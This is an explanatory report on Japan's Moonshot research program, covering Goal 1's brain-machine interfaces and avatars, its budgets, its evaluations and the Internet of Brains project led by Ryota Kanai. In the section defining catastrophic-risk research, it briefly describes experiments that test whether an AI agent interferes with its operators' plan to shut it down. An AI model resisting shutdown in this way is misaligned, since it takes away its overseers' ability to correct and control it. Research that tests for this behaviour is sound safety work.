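# Japan's Moonshot program projects linking brains, avatars and artificial intelligence

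## What is the Moonshot program, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

The Moonshot Research and Development Program is a Japanese government program that funds long-term, high-risk research. Its projects began in fiscal 2020, and it has ten numbered goals, nine set for 2050 and one for 2040. Goal 1 is to free people from the limitations of body, brain, space and time. For this goal, the program funds brain-machine interfaces (BMIs), which turn measured brain activity into commands or text, or send signals into the brain. It also funds cybernetic avatars, which are remotely operated robots or on-screen characters, often partly autonomous, that extend what their operators can do. Ryota Kanai, a consciousness researcher who founded the company Araya, leads the largest brain project, Internet of Brains.

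A consciousness researcher leads an engineering project in the program, which raises the question of whether Moonshot money drew Japanese consciousness science toward joining people with AI and away from research on how AI might cause a catastrophe. The answer depends largely on who picks the projects and what the program requires of them.

### How the program works

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body, sets all the goals except Goal 7, on health, which a separate government headquarters for health policy sets. Four public agencies spend the program's money. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is responsible for seven of the ten goals, including Goal 1, and the other three agencies are responsible for one each.

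Each goal has a program director, who assembles a portfolio of projects that together should cover what the goal requires. Project managers apply through open calls, and each successful applicant runs a single project and its research groups. For Goal 10, on fusion energy, JST received 47 proposals in 2024 and accepted three, according to the science ministry MEXT's *Report on JST's Moonshot Research in Fiscal 2024* (2025). The three managers spent two months revising their plans with JST before research started.

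A project can run for up to ten years but may end sooner. Under the operating rules, which the Cabinet Office set out in *External Evaluation Results and Portfolio Changes for Goals 4 and 5* (2023), outside evaluators examine the work in its third and fifth years, and in its eighth and tenth if it continues that long. In most other years the agency evaluates itself.

These evaluations have led to projects being cut back or ended. Goal 4, on recycling resources, started with 13 projects. After the third-year evaluation, seven continued, three continued with part of their work cut, and three ended. Goal 5, on food, went from ten projects to eight after a feasibility stage. It then dropped another for not addressing food waste directly enough, and called for new proposals. Researchers can stay in the program after their project ends. Toshio Hirano, the director of Goal 7, described one case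 in the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 18th Moonshot Strategy Council* (2026), in which five researchers from a closed project moved into three others.

The fifth-year decision is different because CSTI decides whether a whole goal continues. The Cabinet Office's *On CSTI's Fifth-Year Evaluation* (2024) directs reviewers to look beyond the progress of individual projects and assess whether a goal's managers understand how far they have got toward their 2030 targets, what stands in the way, and how they plan to deal with it. A favourable decision is therefore better evidence about the state of the plan than about whether any particular device works.

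So far the program has cut projects but has not dropped any of its goals. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation of Progress in the Moonshot Program* (2025) recommended that Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6 continue with changed targets. By July 2026 officials were reporting on how those four goals were meeting the conditions attached to that decision, and the Cabinet Office's *Responses to the Conditions of CSTI's Fifth-Year Evaluation* (2026) still listed all ten goals. The Cabinet Office's *How the Fifth-Year Evaluation of Goals 8 and 9 Will Proceed* (2026) scheduled CSTI's decision on those two goals for October to December 2026.

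The program can keep a goal and still change most of the work under it, and Goal 3, on AI robots, is the clearest case. CSTI (2025) noted in its review that developers, mainly in the United States and China, had begun connecting generative AI to humanoid robots, and that the situation had changed greatly since CSTI set the goal. Goal 3 now has a new director, Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo, and humanoid projects that JST selected in 2026, according to JST's page on Goal 3.

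### Where the money came from

Moonshot followed two large programs to fund ambitious research. FIRST, which began in fiscal 2009, gave about 100 billion yen to 30 leading researchers. ImPACT, which ran from fiscal 2014 to 2018, had a budget of 55 billion yen and gave its program managers wide discretion, on the model of the American defence research agency DARPA. Moonshot also gave its managers wide discretion, but it put a director above them and extended the timeline to 2050.

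The agencies hold Moonshot money in multi-year funds, so projects do not depend on each year's budget. According to the Cabinet Office, the first 100 billion yen came from the fiscal 2018 supplementary budget, with 80 billion going to JST and 20 billion to NEDO, the agency for energy and industrial technology. The fiscal 2019 supplementary budget added 10 billion for AMED, the medical research agency, and 5 billion for BRAIN, an agricultural research body. The program received another 80 billion in fiscal 2021, of which JST got 68 billion.

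JST received its largest single payment in March 2024. MEXT reported that the payment was 152.2 billion yen, partly to speed up existing research and partly to open the fusion goal. Smaller grants of between 1.6 and 3 billion yen a year have topped up JST's fund throughout.

JST's *Public Notice on the Innovative Research Fund* (2025) gives the size of the fund as 315.5 billion yen in May 2025. That figure matches the total of all government payments since 2019. The remaining balance was lower, at 201.5 billion yen at the end of March 2025, after a year in which JST spent 36.6 billion on research. Only part of the fund goes to work on brains and avatars, since it also pays for quantum computers, weather control and fusion.

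The other agencies have also received more money since the early budgets. NEDO's *Public Notice on the Moonshot Fund* (2025) lists 50.4 billion yen for Goal 4, about twice what those budgets provided. The *Public Notice on the Innovative Research Fund* (2026), from the agricultural research organisation NARO, lists 12.8 billion yen for Goal 5 as of May 2026. The agriculture ministry's *Moonshot Agricultural Research Program* includes a request for 5.7 billion yen more in fiscal 2027.

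### The ten goals

The table shortens the official wording in JST's *Moonshot R&D Program Overview* (2025). The last column marks the goals where brains, avatars or AI are a substantial part of the work. Nearly every goal uses some AI as a tool, so that alone does not count.

| Goal | Aim | Agency | Brains, avatars or AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free people from limitations of body, brain, space and time by 2050 | JST | **Yes:** all three |
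| 2 | Predict and treat diseases very early by 2050 | JST | In part: dementia |
| 3 | Build AI robots that learn and act alongside people by 2050 | JST | **Yes:** AI |
| 4 | Recycle resources to restore the global environment by 2050 | NEDO | No |
| 5 | Supply food sustainably from unused biological resources by 2050 | BRAIN | No |
| 6 | Build a fault-tolerant universal quantum computer by 2050 | JST | No |
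| 7 | Overcome major diseases so people can enjoy life to 100, by 2040 | AMED | In part: dementia |
| 8 | Control extreme winds and rains by 2050 | JST | No |
| 9 | Increase peace of mind and vitality by 2050 | JST | **Yes:** brains |
| 10 | Put fusion energy to many uses by 2050 | JST | No |

Goal 9 includes more brain research than its title suggests, so counting only Goal 1 projects would understate Moonshot's work in this area. In fiscal 2024, Goal 9 included a project on peace of mind and compassion, led by Hiroshi Imamizu at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), and one by Kenji Matsumoto of Tamagawa University that compares brain indicators between individuals. Kanai also manages his Goal 1 project through ATR. In Goal 3, a project led by Yoshitaka Ushiku of the company OMRON SINIC X aims to develop AI that can do scientific research. Preventing AI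 disasters is not the stated aim of any of the ten goals.

### How a brain-machine interface works

MEXT's *R&D Concept* for Goal 1 (2020) named brain-machine interfaces (BMIs) as an important component technology. Japan was not leading BMI research at the time. It had produced 6.8 percent of the conference papers on BMIs between 2016 and 2018, compared with 22.5 percent of those on "tele-existence", technology that lets a person feel present somewhere else through a robot.

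Most BMIs that read from the brain go through the same four steps, for example when a person steers a robot by imagining hand movements.

1. **Record.** Neurons communicate electrically, and when many of them are active together, electrodes can detect the changing voltage. A cap of electrodes on the scalp samples it hundreds of times a second. This is electroencephalography, or EEG.
2. **Clean.** The voltages are tiny, typically tens of millionths of a volt, and other sources swamp them. Software filters out the hum of the mains supply and tries to remove blinks, jaw clenching and movements of the cap.
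3. **Decode.** A program estimates what the person intends. Imagining a movement of the right hand usually weakens a rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles a second over the left side of the brain, and the reverse holds for the left hand. The program learns each person's pattern from practice trials where the right answer is known, then computes how probable each command is given a new stretch of signal.
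4. **Act.** If "right" is probable enough, the robot turns right. The person sees the result and adjusts, so user and machine both learn.

A decoder can look better than it is if it has few options to choose from or if muscle signals remain in the data after cleaning. An accuracy of 60 percent is impressive with twenty commands but barely better than guessing with two. Facial muscles produce much larger voltages at the scalp than the brain does, so a program that seems to read silent speech from EEG may be detecting small mouth movements instead. Researchers have to rule this out by experiment, for example by recording the muscles separately.

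The position of the electrodes determines how much brain activity can be decoded. EEG electrodes sit on the scalp, so they need no surgery, but the skull and scalp blur the signal, and each electrode picks up a mixture from several centimetres of brain. The blurring also removes most of the fast activity, above roughly 70 cycles a second, that reflects what a small patch of the brain's surface is doing.

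Electrocorticography (ECoG) recovers much of that. A surgeon opens the skull and lays electrodes directly on the brain's surface, where they can separate sources a few millimetres apart. The operation carries risks of bleeding and infection, which are hard to justify for a healthy person who only wants to operate an avatar.

A doctor threads an endovascular electrode through a blood vessel, usually starting from a vein in the neck, until it rests beside the target part of the brain. The skull stays closed, and the signal is generally clearer than EEG. But the electrode can only reach areas with a large enough vessel, it usually covers less of the brain than an ECoG sheet, and it brings a risk of clots. None of the three electrode positions is best for every purpose. A paralysed patient who cannot speak may reasonably accept surgery that a consumer would refuse, and results from such patients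 do not carry over to consumers.

### Consciousness science, human-AI integration and catastrophic-risk research

Whether the money moved researchers from one kind of work to another depends on where the borders between them lie.

*Consciousness science* is the study of what subjective experience is, how the brain produces it and how to measure it. In a standard experiment, researchers show a face to one eye and a house to the other. Most people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture has changed. Brain activity that follows these switches may be linked to the experience itself rather than to the light entering the eye.

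*Human-AI integration* means coupling people closely to AI systems, so that the two perceive, decide or act together. Typing a question to a chatbot is too loose a connection to count. One example is Kanai's project, in which, as JST describes it, AI methods estimate a person's intention from brain activity, signals at the body's surface and interactions, and an avatar then acts on the estimate.

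*Catastrophic-risk research* aims to prevent AI from causing very large harm, including harm from people losing control of it. In one type of experiment, researchers give an AI agent a task in a sealed-off computer system, let it discover that its operators plan to switch it off, and record whether it interferes with the shutdown.

A study's heading depends more on its research question than on its equipment. Decoding "face" or "house" from EEG is consciousness science if the aim is to explain experience, but a step toward integration if the aim is to let someone pick a picture without moving. Some studies belong under two headings. Research on whether an AI system could be conscious is consciousness science, even though its subject is AI, and it is also catastrophic-risk research only if it bears on preventing large-scale harm.

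"Safety" is the word most likely to blur the line between research on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) and research on catastrophic risk. MEXT listed "the safety of artificial intelligence" among the matters needing attention under Goal 1, which could cover anything from a care robot that bumps into a patient to an AI system that nobody can stop. Goal 1 also funds Fumio Shimpo, of Keio University, to work out how to authenticate an avatar and its operator and what the law should require of them. This is useful safety work, but it falls under ELSI, the usual heading for such work in publicly funded science. It would count as catastrophic-risk research only if it dealt with failures on a far larger scale than a stolen or misused avatar.

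## What does Goal 1 ask for, who was paid, and how was the work judged?

According to MEXT, CSTI adopted Goal 1 on 23 January 2020, with two targets for 2030 and two for 2050. The targets concern remote-controlled avatars and stronger human abilities, and AI does not appear in any of them.

### The original targets

One pair of targets in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* covers the infrastructure for avatars. By 2030, one person should be able to operate more than ten avatars for a single task "at the same speed and accuracy as one avatar". By 2050, groups of people should be able to carry out large, complex tasks with many avatars and robots.

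The other pair covers "cybernetic avatar life". By 2030, anyone who wants to should be able to augment their physical, cognitive and perceptual capabilities for specific tasks, and by 2050 to do so "to the top level". Researchers also had to propose a new lifestyle that society would welcome, and spread it by 2050.

The ten-avatar target is easy to check by counting the avatars and timing the operator, but the augmentation target for 2030 has no such test, since a good hearing aid already augments perception for specific tasks. A project could meet the augmentation target with brain implants, robot arms or a better headset.

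Nobody can steer ten robots by hand as fast as one, so the avatars have to do some of the work themselves. But CSTI wrote the targets almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Kanai's project started nearly two years before that release. The goal he applied under was therefore not a plan to join people with today's language models, whatever the project became later.

The stated reason for the goal was Japan's shortage of workers. Norihiro Hagita, the program director for Goal 1 and a specialist in robots that assist daily life, explained it in a JSTnews interview, *A Society Free from Limitations of Body, Brain, Space and Time by 2050* (2021). He argued that births are falling and the population is ageing, while many older people and carers want to do more but have too many constraints to act freely. Avatars, he said, would let them take part from wherever they are. ATR's *The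 Ishiguro Project* gives the same reason. Hagita (2025), in a progress report with the same title as the interview, expected the working-age population to shrink by 6 percent by 2030 and 24 percent by 2050.

A JST publicity leaflet depicts people installing an artist's senses in their brains to expand their own talent. Neither the targets nor the later milestones require anything like this.

### Seven projects and their budgets

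Hagita briefed applicants five weeks after CSTI set the goal, according to the date on *Explanation of the R&D Policy* (Hagita, 2020). JST then selected project managers in two rounds. In December 2020 it chose Kanai and two managers who work on avatars for social use, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and Kouta Minamizawa. In December 2022 it added four more. Two work on devices and cells inside the body, which the program also calls cybernetic avatars because doctors would control them from outside. The other two work on the law, authentication and dependable networks that society would need before it could trust avatars.

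The budgets below come from JST's *External Program Evaluation for Goal 1, Fiscal 2025* (2026) and cover all contracted research in the first five years.

| Manager | Subject | Start | Billion yen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Ishiguro, Osaka University | Robots and on-screen avatars that talk with people, several to one operator | Dec 2020 | 9.08 | 32% |
| **Ryota Kanai, ATR** | **Brain-machine interfaces and the avatars people control with them** | **Dec 2020** | **6.34** | **23%** |
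| Kouta Minamizawa, Keio University | Sharing skills and experiences through avatars, including remote work by disabled people | Dec 2020 | 2.99 | 11% |
| Yoko Yamanishi, Kyushu University | Engineered cells that find and remove diseased cells | Dec 2022 | 2.99 | 11% |
| Fumio Shimpo, Keio University | Law, ethics and authentication for avatars | Dec 2022 | 2.30 | 8% |
| Takeshi Matsumura, NICT | Networks that keep remote control stable | Dec 2022 | 2.26 | 8% |
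| Fumihito Arai, University of Tokyo | Capsules and other small devices that measure and treat the body from inside | Dec 2022 | 2.15 | 8% |
| Total | | | 28.11 | |

Kanai's share was 6.34 billion of 28.11 billion yen, or about 23 percent. It was probably higher at first, because four of the projects ran only in the last three of the five years. If every project had spent its money evenly, Kanai's would have accounted for about 34 percent of Goal 1's research spending in the first two years and 18 percent after that.

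The 23 percent is also only a rough guide to how much Goal 1 spent on brain research. Some of that research falls outside Kanai's budget, because Ishiguro's project includes work on an implant for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Part of Kanai's budget, meanwhile, went to exoskeleton robots, guidebooks and public outreach. JST's table has no breakdown by subject.

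Goal 1's entire five-year research budget equals about 9 percent of what the government had paid into JST's Moonshot fund by May 2025. The budget for Kanai's project equals about 2 percent, which is a lot of money for one research manager but a small part of the program.

### How the program measured success

The program set its own milestones for 2023, 2025 and 2030. For Kanai's field, the 2025 milestone was technology that conveys to other people the words and actions a person has only thought of. Hagita reported that the program had met this and the four other technical milestones for 2025. The brain milestone, at least as worded, has no minimum accuracy, vocabulary or number of users, so outsiders can learn little about how well the technology works from the fact that it was met.

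Outside reviewers had raised a similar problem two years earlier. According to Hagita (2023), a progress report of the same title, they complained that the aims for 2030 and 2050 were unclear and needed numbers. They also found the definition of a cybernetic avatar vague, and worried that the program was concentrating on individual technologies without showing what they would change in society.

Hagita answered with two indicators. The first is the number of industries that use avatars, out of the 16 in Japan's GDP statistics, with a target of ten by 2030 and all 16 by 2050. The second is the number of avatar users, whether of working age, over 65 or abroad.

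The count of industries had reached six by April 2025 and nine by the end of the year. But an industry counts as soon as a project has run a demonstration in it, so a short trial in one shop adds as much to the count as avatars in every shop in the country.

The user indicator was weaker still. When the program reported on it, Hagita listed the kinds of people who had taken part, from children and patients to doctors and politicians, without giving a total. The café where disabled people serve customers through robots had attracted about 160,000 visitors, and 180 people in all had worked as operators there and at its travelling versions. These figures cover one of the seven projects, and most of the people counted were customers who met an avatar rather than operated one.

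A think tank also estimated for the program that, if uptake is high, avatars would add 5.5 trillion yen to the economy in 2030 and 68 trillion yen in 2050. Hagita gave separate figures for avatars in society and avatars in the body, but none for brain-machine interfaces, which he counted at the time among the avatars in society.

To do well on these two indicators, a manager would look for more industries and more users. Neither indicator depends on how accurately a computer reads a brain, and explaining how the brain produces experience or preventing an accident with AI would not in itself raise either one.

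The reviewers used wider lists of criteria. For each project, the list in JST's *External Project Evaluations for Goal 1, Fiscal 2025* covers aims, progress compared with rivals in Japan and abroad, prospects, team, management and data sharing. It also includes private funding, spin-off companies, international work, boldness, value for money and dialogue with the public. The reviewers judged the program as a whole on a similar list that added the balance of its projects and Hagita's management. Neither list has a separate entry for ethics or safety, though the reviewers commented on both.

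### Who reviewed whom

Under JST's rules, the program director, Hagita, evaluates the projects, although JST calls the reviews external. He also oversees the seven projects, controls a reserve that he can distribute among them and meets their managers every month. He graded the projects on 29 and 30 August 2025 with help from his deputy, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, and eleven advisers.

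There are practical reasons for the director to grade the projects. He knows the work in detail, and someone has to be able to move money from a weak project to a strong one. But Hagita's program looks good when its projects do, so his grades are not independent evidence that the projects succeeded.

Some of the evaluators also had ties to the institutions whose projects they judged. According to his Cabinet Office career summary, Hagita ran laboratories at ATR, which hosts Kanai's project, from 2001, joined its board in 2011, and moved to Osaka University of Arts in 2019. Among the advisers, Hideyuki Tokuda is president of NICT, the national communications research institute where Matsumura works, and Miwako Doi is its auditor. JST published one list of evaluators for all seven projects and did not note any recusals. These ties do not show that any grade was wrong, and Matsumura's project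 received some of the sharpest criticism.

The review of the whole program was more independent. Eight technical experts met on 23 September 2025, including Arianna Menciassi, Cecilia Laschi and Giulio Sandini, who hold posts in Italy and Singapore, and the president of a Japanese medical university. JST's governing committee, also with eight members, then decided the overall grade on 27 November. Shojiro Nishio sat on both panels. JST lists nobody on either panel with a post in consciousness science, so neither was well placed to notice whether that side of Kanai's work was growing or shrinking.

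CSTI, which had the final decision, met the next day, so the governing committee's verdict had little time to influence the outcome. CSTI had already heard Hagita's case in April, before any of the 2025 reviews. For Goals 8 and 9, the Cabinet Office has more sensibly scheduled JST's reviews before CSTI's hearing.

### The grades of 2025

An S means that a project carried out a sound plan and got better results than expected. An A means that both the plan and the results were broadly appropriate.

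| Manager | 2023 grade | 2025 grade | 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishiguro | S | S | Accelerate |
| Kanai | S | S | Accelerate |
| Minamizawa | A | A | Continue |
| Yamanishi | A | S | Continue |
| Arai | A | S | Continue |
| Shimpo | A | A | Continue, with conditions |
| Matsumura | A | A | Continue, with conditions |

The 2023 grades for the four newer projects were provisional because they had been running for only about half a year. No project got less than an A in either round, and JST closed none of them. Because the grades varied so little, the decisions and comments are more informative.

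The evaluators' decision on Kanai's project improved from "continue" in 2023 to "accelerate" in 2025. They praised the project for using AI to coordinate four kinds of brain-machine interface, for recordings from inside pigs' veins, for wheelchair control and for fast typing with implants. They also credited Kanai for serving as vice-chair of the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. For the next five years, they wanted trials of working services in real settings and closer ties with the projects on devices inside the body. Their assessment does not mention consciousness, either as an achievement or as something to pursue.

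Ishiguro's project had built a system for running 1,000 avatars, held 94 field trials and put on more than 18,000 performances at the Osaka world exposition. The evaluators wanted him to move faster, arguing that Japan now needed to turn this lead over its competitors into products quickly. In 2023 the same decision had come with a larger budget, for a base in Dubai.

The evaluators praised Minamizawa's project for the café but noted that some of its other work had not reached large trials. They asked the team to decide which skills it would pass on through avatars and how people would share them.

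Shimpo's project could continue only if it reorganised and strengthened its authentication work. The evaluators doubted that the team's combination of several biometric checks was practical, and found that its face recognition by itself fell short of international standards. They recommended testing against outside benchmarks, such as those of the American standards agency NIST. They viewed the legal work more favourably, especially the team's help with a Japanese standard for managing AI systems.

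The condition for Matsumura was to bring in new people. The project is supposed to develop networks through which many operators can control many avatars together. The evaluators found that it had no adequate overall design for this and that the team had not started on several basic decisions, including which research topics to drop. They suggested adding a deputy manager with a different outlook.

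The program as a whole also got an S, up from a 2023 verdict that results were in line with expectations. The technical assessment was an A+. JST published comments from the reviewers, who thought Japan had an outstanding competitive lead in the field. Hagita also pointed to four new companies and more than 10 billion yen raised by start-ups linked to Goal 1. But the reviewers asked him to explain, in terms the public could understand, how avatars would make society more productive. Higher productivity had been the main justification for the goal from the start, so the lack of a clear explanation after five years was a serious gap.

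In 2023 the reviewers warned that avatars could become tools of war and called for a discussion of their use as weapons. Nobody seems to have acted on this. The three issues Hagita then selected for follow-up did not include it, and the published comments of 2025 do not mention it.

### CSTI changes the targets

In April 2025 Hagita proposed keeping both targets for 2030, with more international trials and a wider range of industries. He proposed this despite telling CSTI that much had changed outside the program. Companies such as NVIDIA, Tesla and OpenAI were using remote-controlled robots to teach AI how to move, and Neuralink had begun human trials of its implant.

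CSTI drew a different conclusion and, on 28 November 2025, let Goal 1 continue with new targets for 2030 and the same targets for 2050. In the Cabinet Office's text of the decision, CSTI described progress as better than expected but explained the change by pointing, as it did for Goal 3, to the rise of generative AI and humanoid robots. It said that avatars now had to complement AI robots, and that brain-machine interfaces were advancing quickly together with AI and needed private investment to become a business.

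| Area | Original target for 2030 | New target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar infrastructure | One person operates ten or more avatars on one task, as fast and accurately as one avatar | Several people remotely operate ten or more avatars or robots on several tasks, so that anyone can take part in varied social activities, on infrastructure that ensures safety, security and reliability |
| Avatars at work | Anyone who wishes can augment physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities for specific tasks, and researchers propose a new lifestyle | Proof of concept for remote work through avatars or robots that can talk, hold things and move, and that let people share experiences and combine skills; avatars that private investors could fund |
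| Brain-machine interfaces | No separate target | Accurate estimates of letters and images that a person imagines; proof of concept for better communication by people with disabilities; money secured for later clinical trials |
| Avatars in the body | No separate target | Communication between avatars in the body and the outside; proof of concept for treatment with few side effects; money secured for later clinical trials |

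The revision only partly raised the target for infrastructure, although the Cabinet Office described it as raising the targets. Operators now have to handle several tasks instead of one, which is harder. But they no longer have to match the speed and accuracy of a single avatar, and several people can share the work. On a literal reading, ten people with one avatar each would meet the new target if they worked on more than one task.

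The change for brain-machine interfaces matters more to human-AI integration. The target used to cover anyone who wanted greater abilities, but now covers only communication for people with disabilities. This excludes a healthy person who wants to think together with an AI system, though the 2050 target still includes augmentation for everyone. The new targets also leave out AI, even though it was a main reason for changing them.

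The new brain target for 2030 is also modest. It requires a proof of concept and funding for clinical trials, and a project could deliver both without having a product that patients can buy.

CSTI attached nine conditions and wanted a response by the end of March 2026. Several address weaknesses that reviewers had already found: no benchmarks for comparing the technology with work elsewhere, no specific technical levels for the eighth and tenth years, and no detailed plan for bringing the technology into use in society. CSTI also told the projects to hand over to younger leaders by the eighth-year review, so the research can continue after the program ends.

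### The second half

The second half began on 1 December 2025. Hagita presented his plan on 5 March 2026 to the Strategy Promotion Council, which approves and advises on the mix of projects and how the program divides its money. According to the Cabinet Office, the state minister for science policy chairs the council. The office's minutes list company directors, members of CSTI and the president of a pharmaceutical university among the council's members that day.

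All seven managers stay. In the new plan, Hagita (2026) gave each target a lead manager. Ishiguro leads on infrastructure and on avatars at work, Arai on avatars in the body, and Kanai on brain-machine interfaces, with Ishiguro taking part. Basic research remains one of the program's four layers, and Hagita's examples are mathematics, brain science, cognitive science and behavioural economics. Consciousness science could fit there, but he does not list it.

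Much of the plan is about starting businesses. By 2028, avatars should be raising productivity in fields such as finance, retail and property, and there should be technology to help people who cannot live unaided. By 2030, two services should be operating commercially. One would let people work through avatars, starting with manufacturing, where Murata Machinery and Mitsubishi Motors are possible partners. Hagita's example is a factory where workers spend more than 30 minutes getting in and out of the clean room. The other service would help people with severe disabilities live independently by combining brain-machine interfaces, robots and sensors inside the body. WITH ALS, an association for people with the disease, may run it.

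Hagita also dropped the count of industries, which had reached nine, one short of its 2030 target. Its replacement is meant to capture the balance between what people produce through avatars and their physical and mental health, but he did not explain how to calculate it. The new indicator is closer to the goal's purpose, since an avatar that lets someone work more but makes them ill does not free them. The number of users remains as the other indicator.

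To meet the condition on benchmarks, the program plans a set of tests covering conversation, robots, brain-machine interfaces and devices in the body. Hagita's earlier examples of international comparison came from Ishiguro's project, which had entered competitions in fields such as speech synthesis. Work on the new tests began in January 2026 at a workshop with the BioRobotics Institute in Pisa. Menciassi, who had helped review the program four months earlier, works at the institute. The institute is a sensible partner because it covers all the relevant fields, but the benchmarks will be more convincing if other groups help to set them.

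The money will go mainly to the lead managers and to work shared between projects, which is to get about 35 percent of the total. Kanai should benefit from both, since his project leads its own target and already works with Ishiguro's, Minamizawa's and Arai's. Hagita is also considering cooperation on brain technology with the K Program, a separate government program for technologies important to economic security. The plan has no yen total for the second half and no budgets for individual projects, so it is not yet clear how much extra money, if any, "accelerate" will bring Kanai.

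## How is the Internet of Brains project organised, and what does Araya do in it?

Internet of Brains is the working name of a project that JST funds under grant JPMJMS2012. JST's *Liberation from Biological Limitations via Physical, Cognitive and Perceptual Augmentation* has the same title as the project's official one. Kanai is chief executive of Araya, but the project's formal host is ATR. In his *Implementation Report for Fiscal 2024*, Kanai explained that he took a post at ATR because it had long experience of running national projects. ATR handles the contracts, employs support staff and reports to JST, while a team from ATR and Araya helps Kanai manage the research.

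Kanai has a good deal of power over the groups. From the start he told their leaders that he would adjust budgets according to how well their work fitted the project's aims, and from fiscal 2022 he told them when it did not fit. This gave researchers with other interests a financial reason to move toward brain-machine interfaces. The groups also need his approval before they publish, and he chairs the committee that must agree before anyone licenses the project's patents. ATR hosts the project and handles the contracts, but Kanai still oversees work at his own company.

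Sub-managers handle some of the project's daily management. According to JST, the project formed two teams in January 2022, one led by Junichi Ushiba of Keio University and the other by Shuntaro Sasai of Araya. By fiscal 2023, the project had four sub-managers.

### Five parts, 24 tasks

In fiscal 2024 the project had 24 tasks in five parts. They had 23 leaders, because Ushiba led two.

| Part | Task leaders in fiscal 2024 | Not on JST's list in late 2026 |
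|---|---|---|
| 1. Interfaces | Junichi Ushiba (Keio University); Shinichi Furuya, Ai Koizumi (Sony CSL); Katsumi Watanabe (Waseda University) | Koizumi, Watanabe |
| 2. Middleware | **Shuntaro Sasai, Kai Arulkumaran (Araya)**; Ryusuke Hayashi (AIST); Masafumi Oizumi, Junichi Rekimoto (University of Tokyo); Hideki Koike (Institute of Science Tokyo) | Sasai, Arulkumaran, Hayashi, Koike |
| 3. Core technology | Takufumi Yanagisawa (Osaka University); Edward Chang (University of California, San Francisco); Hiroaki Wake (National Institute for Physiological Sciences); Misako Komatsu (Institute of Science Tokyo); Yukio Nishimura (Tokyo Metropolitan Institute of Medical Science) | Komatsu, Nishimura |
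| 4. Common foundations | **Ryota Kanai, Kan Akutsu (Araya)**; Mitsuaki Takemi, Keigo Komamura, Junichi Ushiba (Keio University) | Nobody, though Ushiba now appears only under part 1 |
| 5. Minimally invasive devices | Tsuyoshi Sekitani, Hajime Nakamura, Takafumi Uemura (Osaka University); David Grayden (University of Melbourne) | Nobody |

Sony CSL is Sony Computer Science Laboratories, and AIST is a large public institute for industrial research. Sony CSL's president, Hiroaki Kitano, helped grade the project in 2025, which is another tie between the evaluators and those they evaluated.

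Of the project's five parts, 1, 3 and 5 are different ways of getting a signal out of the brain, not successive steps. Part 2 works out what the signal means and how a machine should respond. Part 4 provides a shared software platform, legal work, consumer guidance and publicity.

Suppose a user wants a robot arm in another city to pick up a block. With the equipment from part 1, the user puts on an EEG sensor shaped like headphones, and software from Ushiba's group adapts to that person's brain rhythms in about 30 seconds. Other sensors can add information. JST's *Development of IoB Interfaces* describes steering an avatar more accurately by also detecting when the user leans or looks in the direction they want to go.

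The recording then goes to the middleware. A decoder from Sasai's group estimates which word the user has in mind and sends it over the internet to an AI agent built by Arulkumaran's group. The agent works out the movements, so the user doesn't have to steer the arm's joints. The two Araya groups had tried this combination with a distant robot arm by March 2023, according to JST's *IoB Middleware* (2023). Part 4's platform is meant to make the same connection work with many sensors and avatars, without a new link for each pair.

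For a patient with an implant, the signal comes from part 3 instead. According to JST's *IoB Core technology*, the groups there develop methods in animals and apply them to people. Yanagisawa's and Chang's groups decode their own patients' recordings. Part 3 also covers putting information into the brain. Kanai acknowledged that the project had found no suitable way to do this for its communication work until Wake joined in fiscal 2024. Wake's method uses patterns of light to activate chosen neurons in mice.

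Part 5 began in August 2022. Its endovascular electrodes are meant as a compromise between the other two sources, according to JST's *Research and Development of Minimally Invasive BMI*. Sekitani's group makes thin, flexible electrodes, and Nakamura, a doctor, works on getting them into veins in the brain. Grayden, who joined from Melbourne, had helped to develop the Stentrode, an earlier electrode for blood vessels. Uemura is building sensors for sodium and potassium in body fluids, which could connect the project to Goal 1's work on devices inside the body.

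Data and people also move between the parts in less orderly ways. Yanagisawa's and Komatsu's groups gave brain recordings to Hayashi, who used them to study how information might pass between brains and AI systems. Oizumi tested his mathematics on EEG that Takemi's group had recorded while stimulating volunteers' brains with a magnetic coil. Osaka and Melbourne exchanged postdoctoral researchers, and Yanagisawa sent staff to Chang's laboratory to analyse recordings of attempted speech.

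By the end of fiscal 2024, Akutsu's prototype could control a robot using a mixture of EEG, muscle signals and a keyboard. The project had not finished the general version, and Kanai's group was still extending the system to work with Sasai's decoder.

### Araya's four tasks

Araya led four of the 24 tasks, two in the middleware and two in the common foundations. Universities, public institutes and Sony CSL led the other 20, including all the work on implants and blood vessels.

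Sasai's task was to decode speech from EEG. His group trained a neural network on a large set of recordings to match segments of brain activity to segments of speech. Patients can provide only a little data, so the group trained one model on data from both patients and healthy volunteers, with a small adjustable layer for each person.

In the year that ended in March 2023, Sasai's group also connected a decoder to Gmail and ChatGPT. ChatGPT drafted several replies to an email, and the user chose one by saying the name of a colour, which the system read from brain activity. This is a fairly clear case of human-AI integration. Araya added ChatGPT to the project within about four months of its release in November 2022.

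Arulkumaran's official task was to coordinate many agents, though much of the work in fiscal 2024 concerned single robots. His group used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to teach robots to rearrange objects and open containers. The group also improved remote control, partly because a person operating a robot produces examples for the robot to learn from. It built software that lets two people do a task together through brain-machine interfaces, and began using models that handle both images and language to help robots interpret situations.

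Akutsu runs OpenCA, the open platform for avatars. It grew out of Kanai's task and became a separate one in fiscal 2024. A user connects several devices and chooses on a screen which signal triggers which command. The software runs on ROS 2, a widely used open-source system for robots, and Akutsu's group intends to release it openly too. Researchers who tried it gave the group a list of problems to fix, including delays and unstable signals. In January 2025 the project started joint research with Dubai Future Lab, reusing the contract arrangements that Ishiguro's project had worked out there. OpenCA was due to become a joint effort across Goal 1 from fiscal 2025.

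Kanai's own task combines planning, surveys and small experiments. In fiscal 2024 his group reviewed research on artificial memory implants and commissioned a comparison of the project's vein electrodes with devices from Synchron and Neuralink. It also helped with a guidebook for companies that sell brain devices. According to JST's *Study of issues common to the project and R&D for social implementation*, the team produced 11 new works for *Neu World*, a science-fiction project meant to get the public talking about brain technology.

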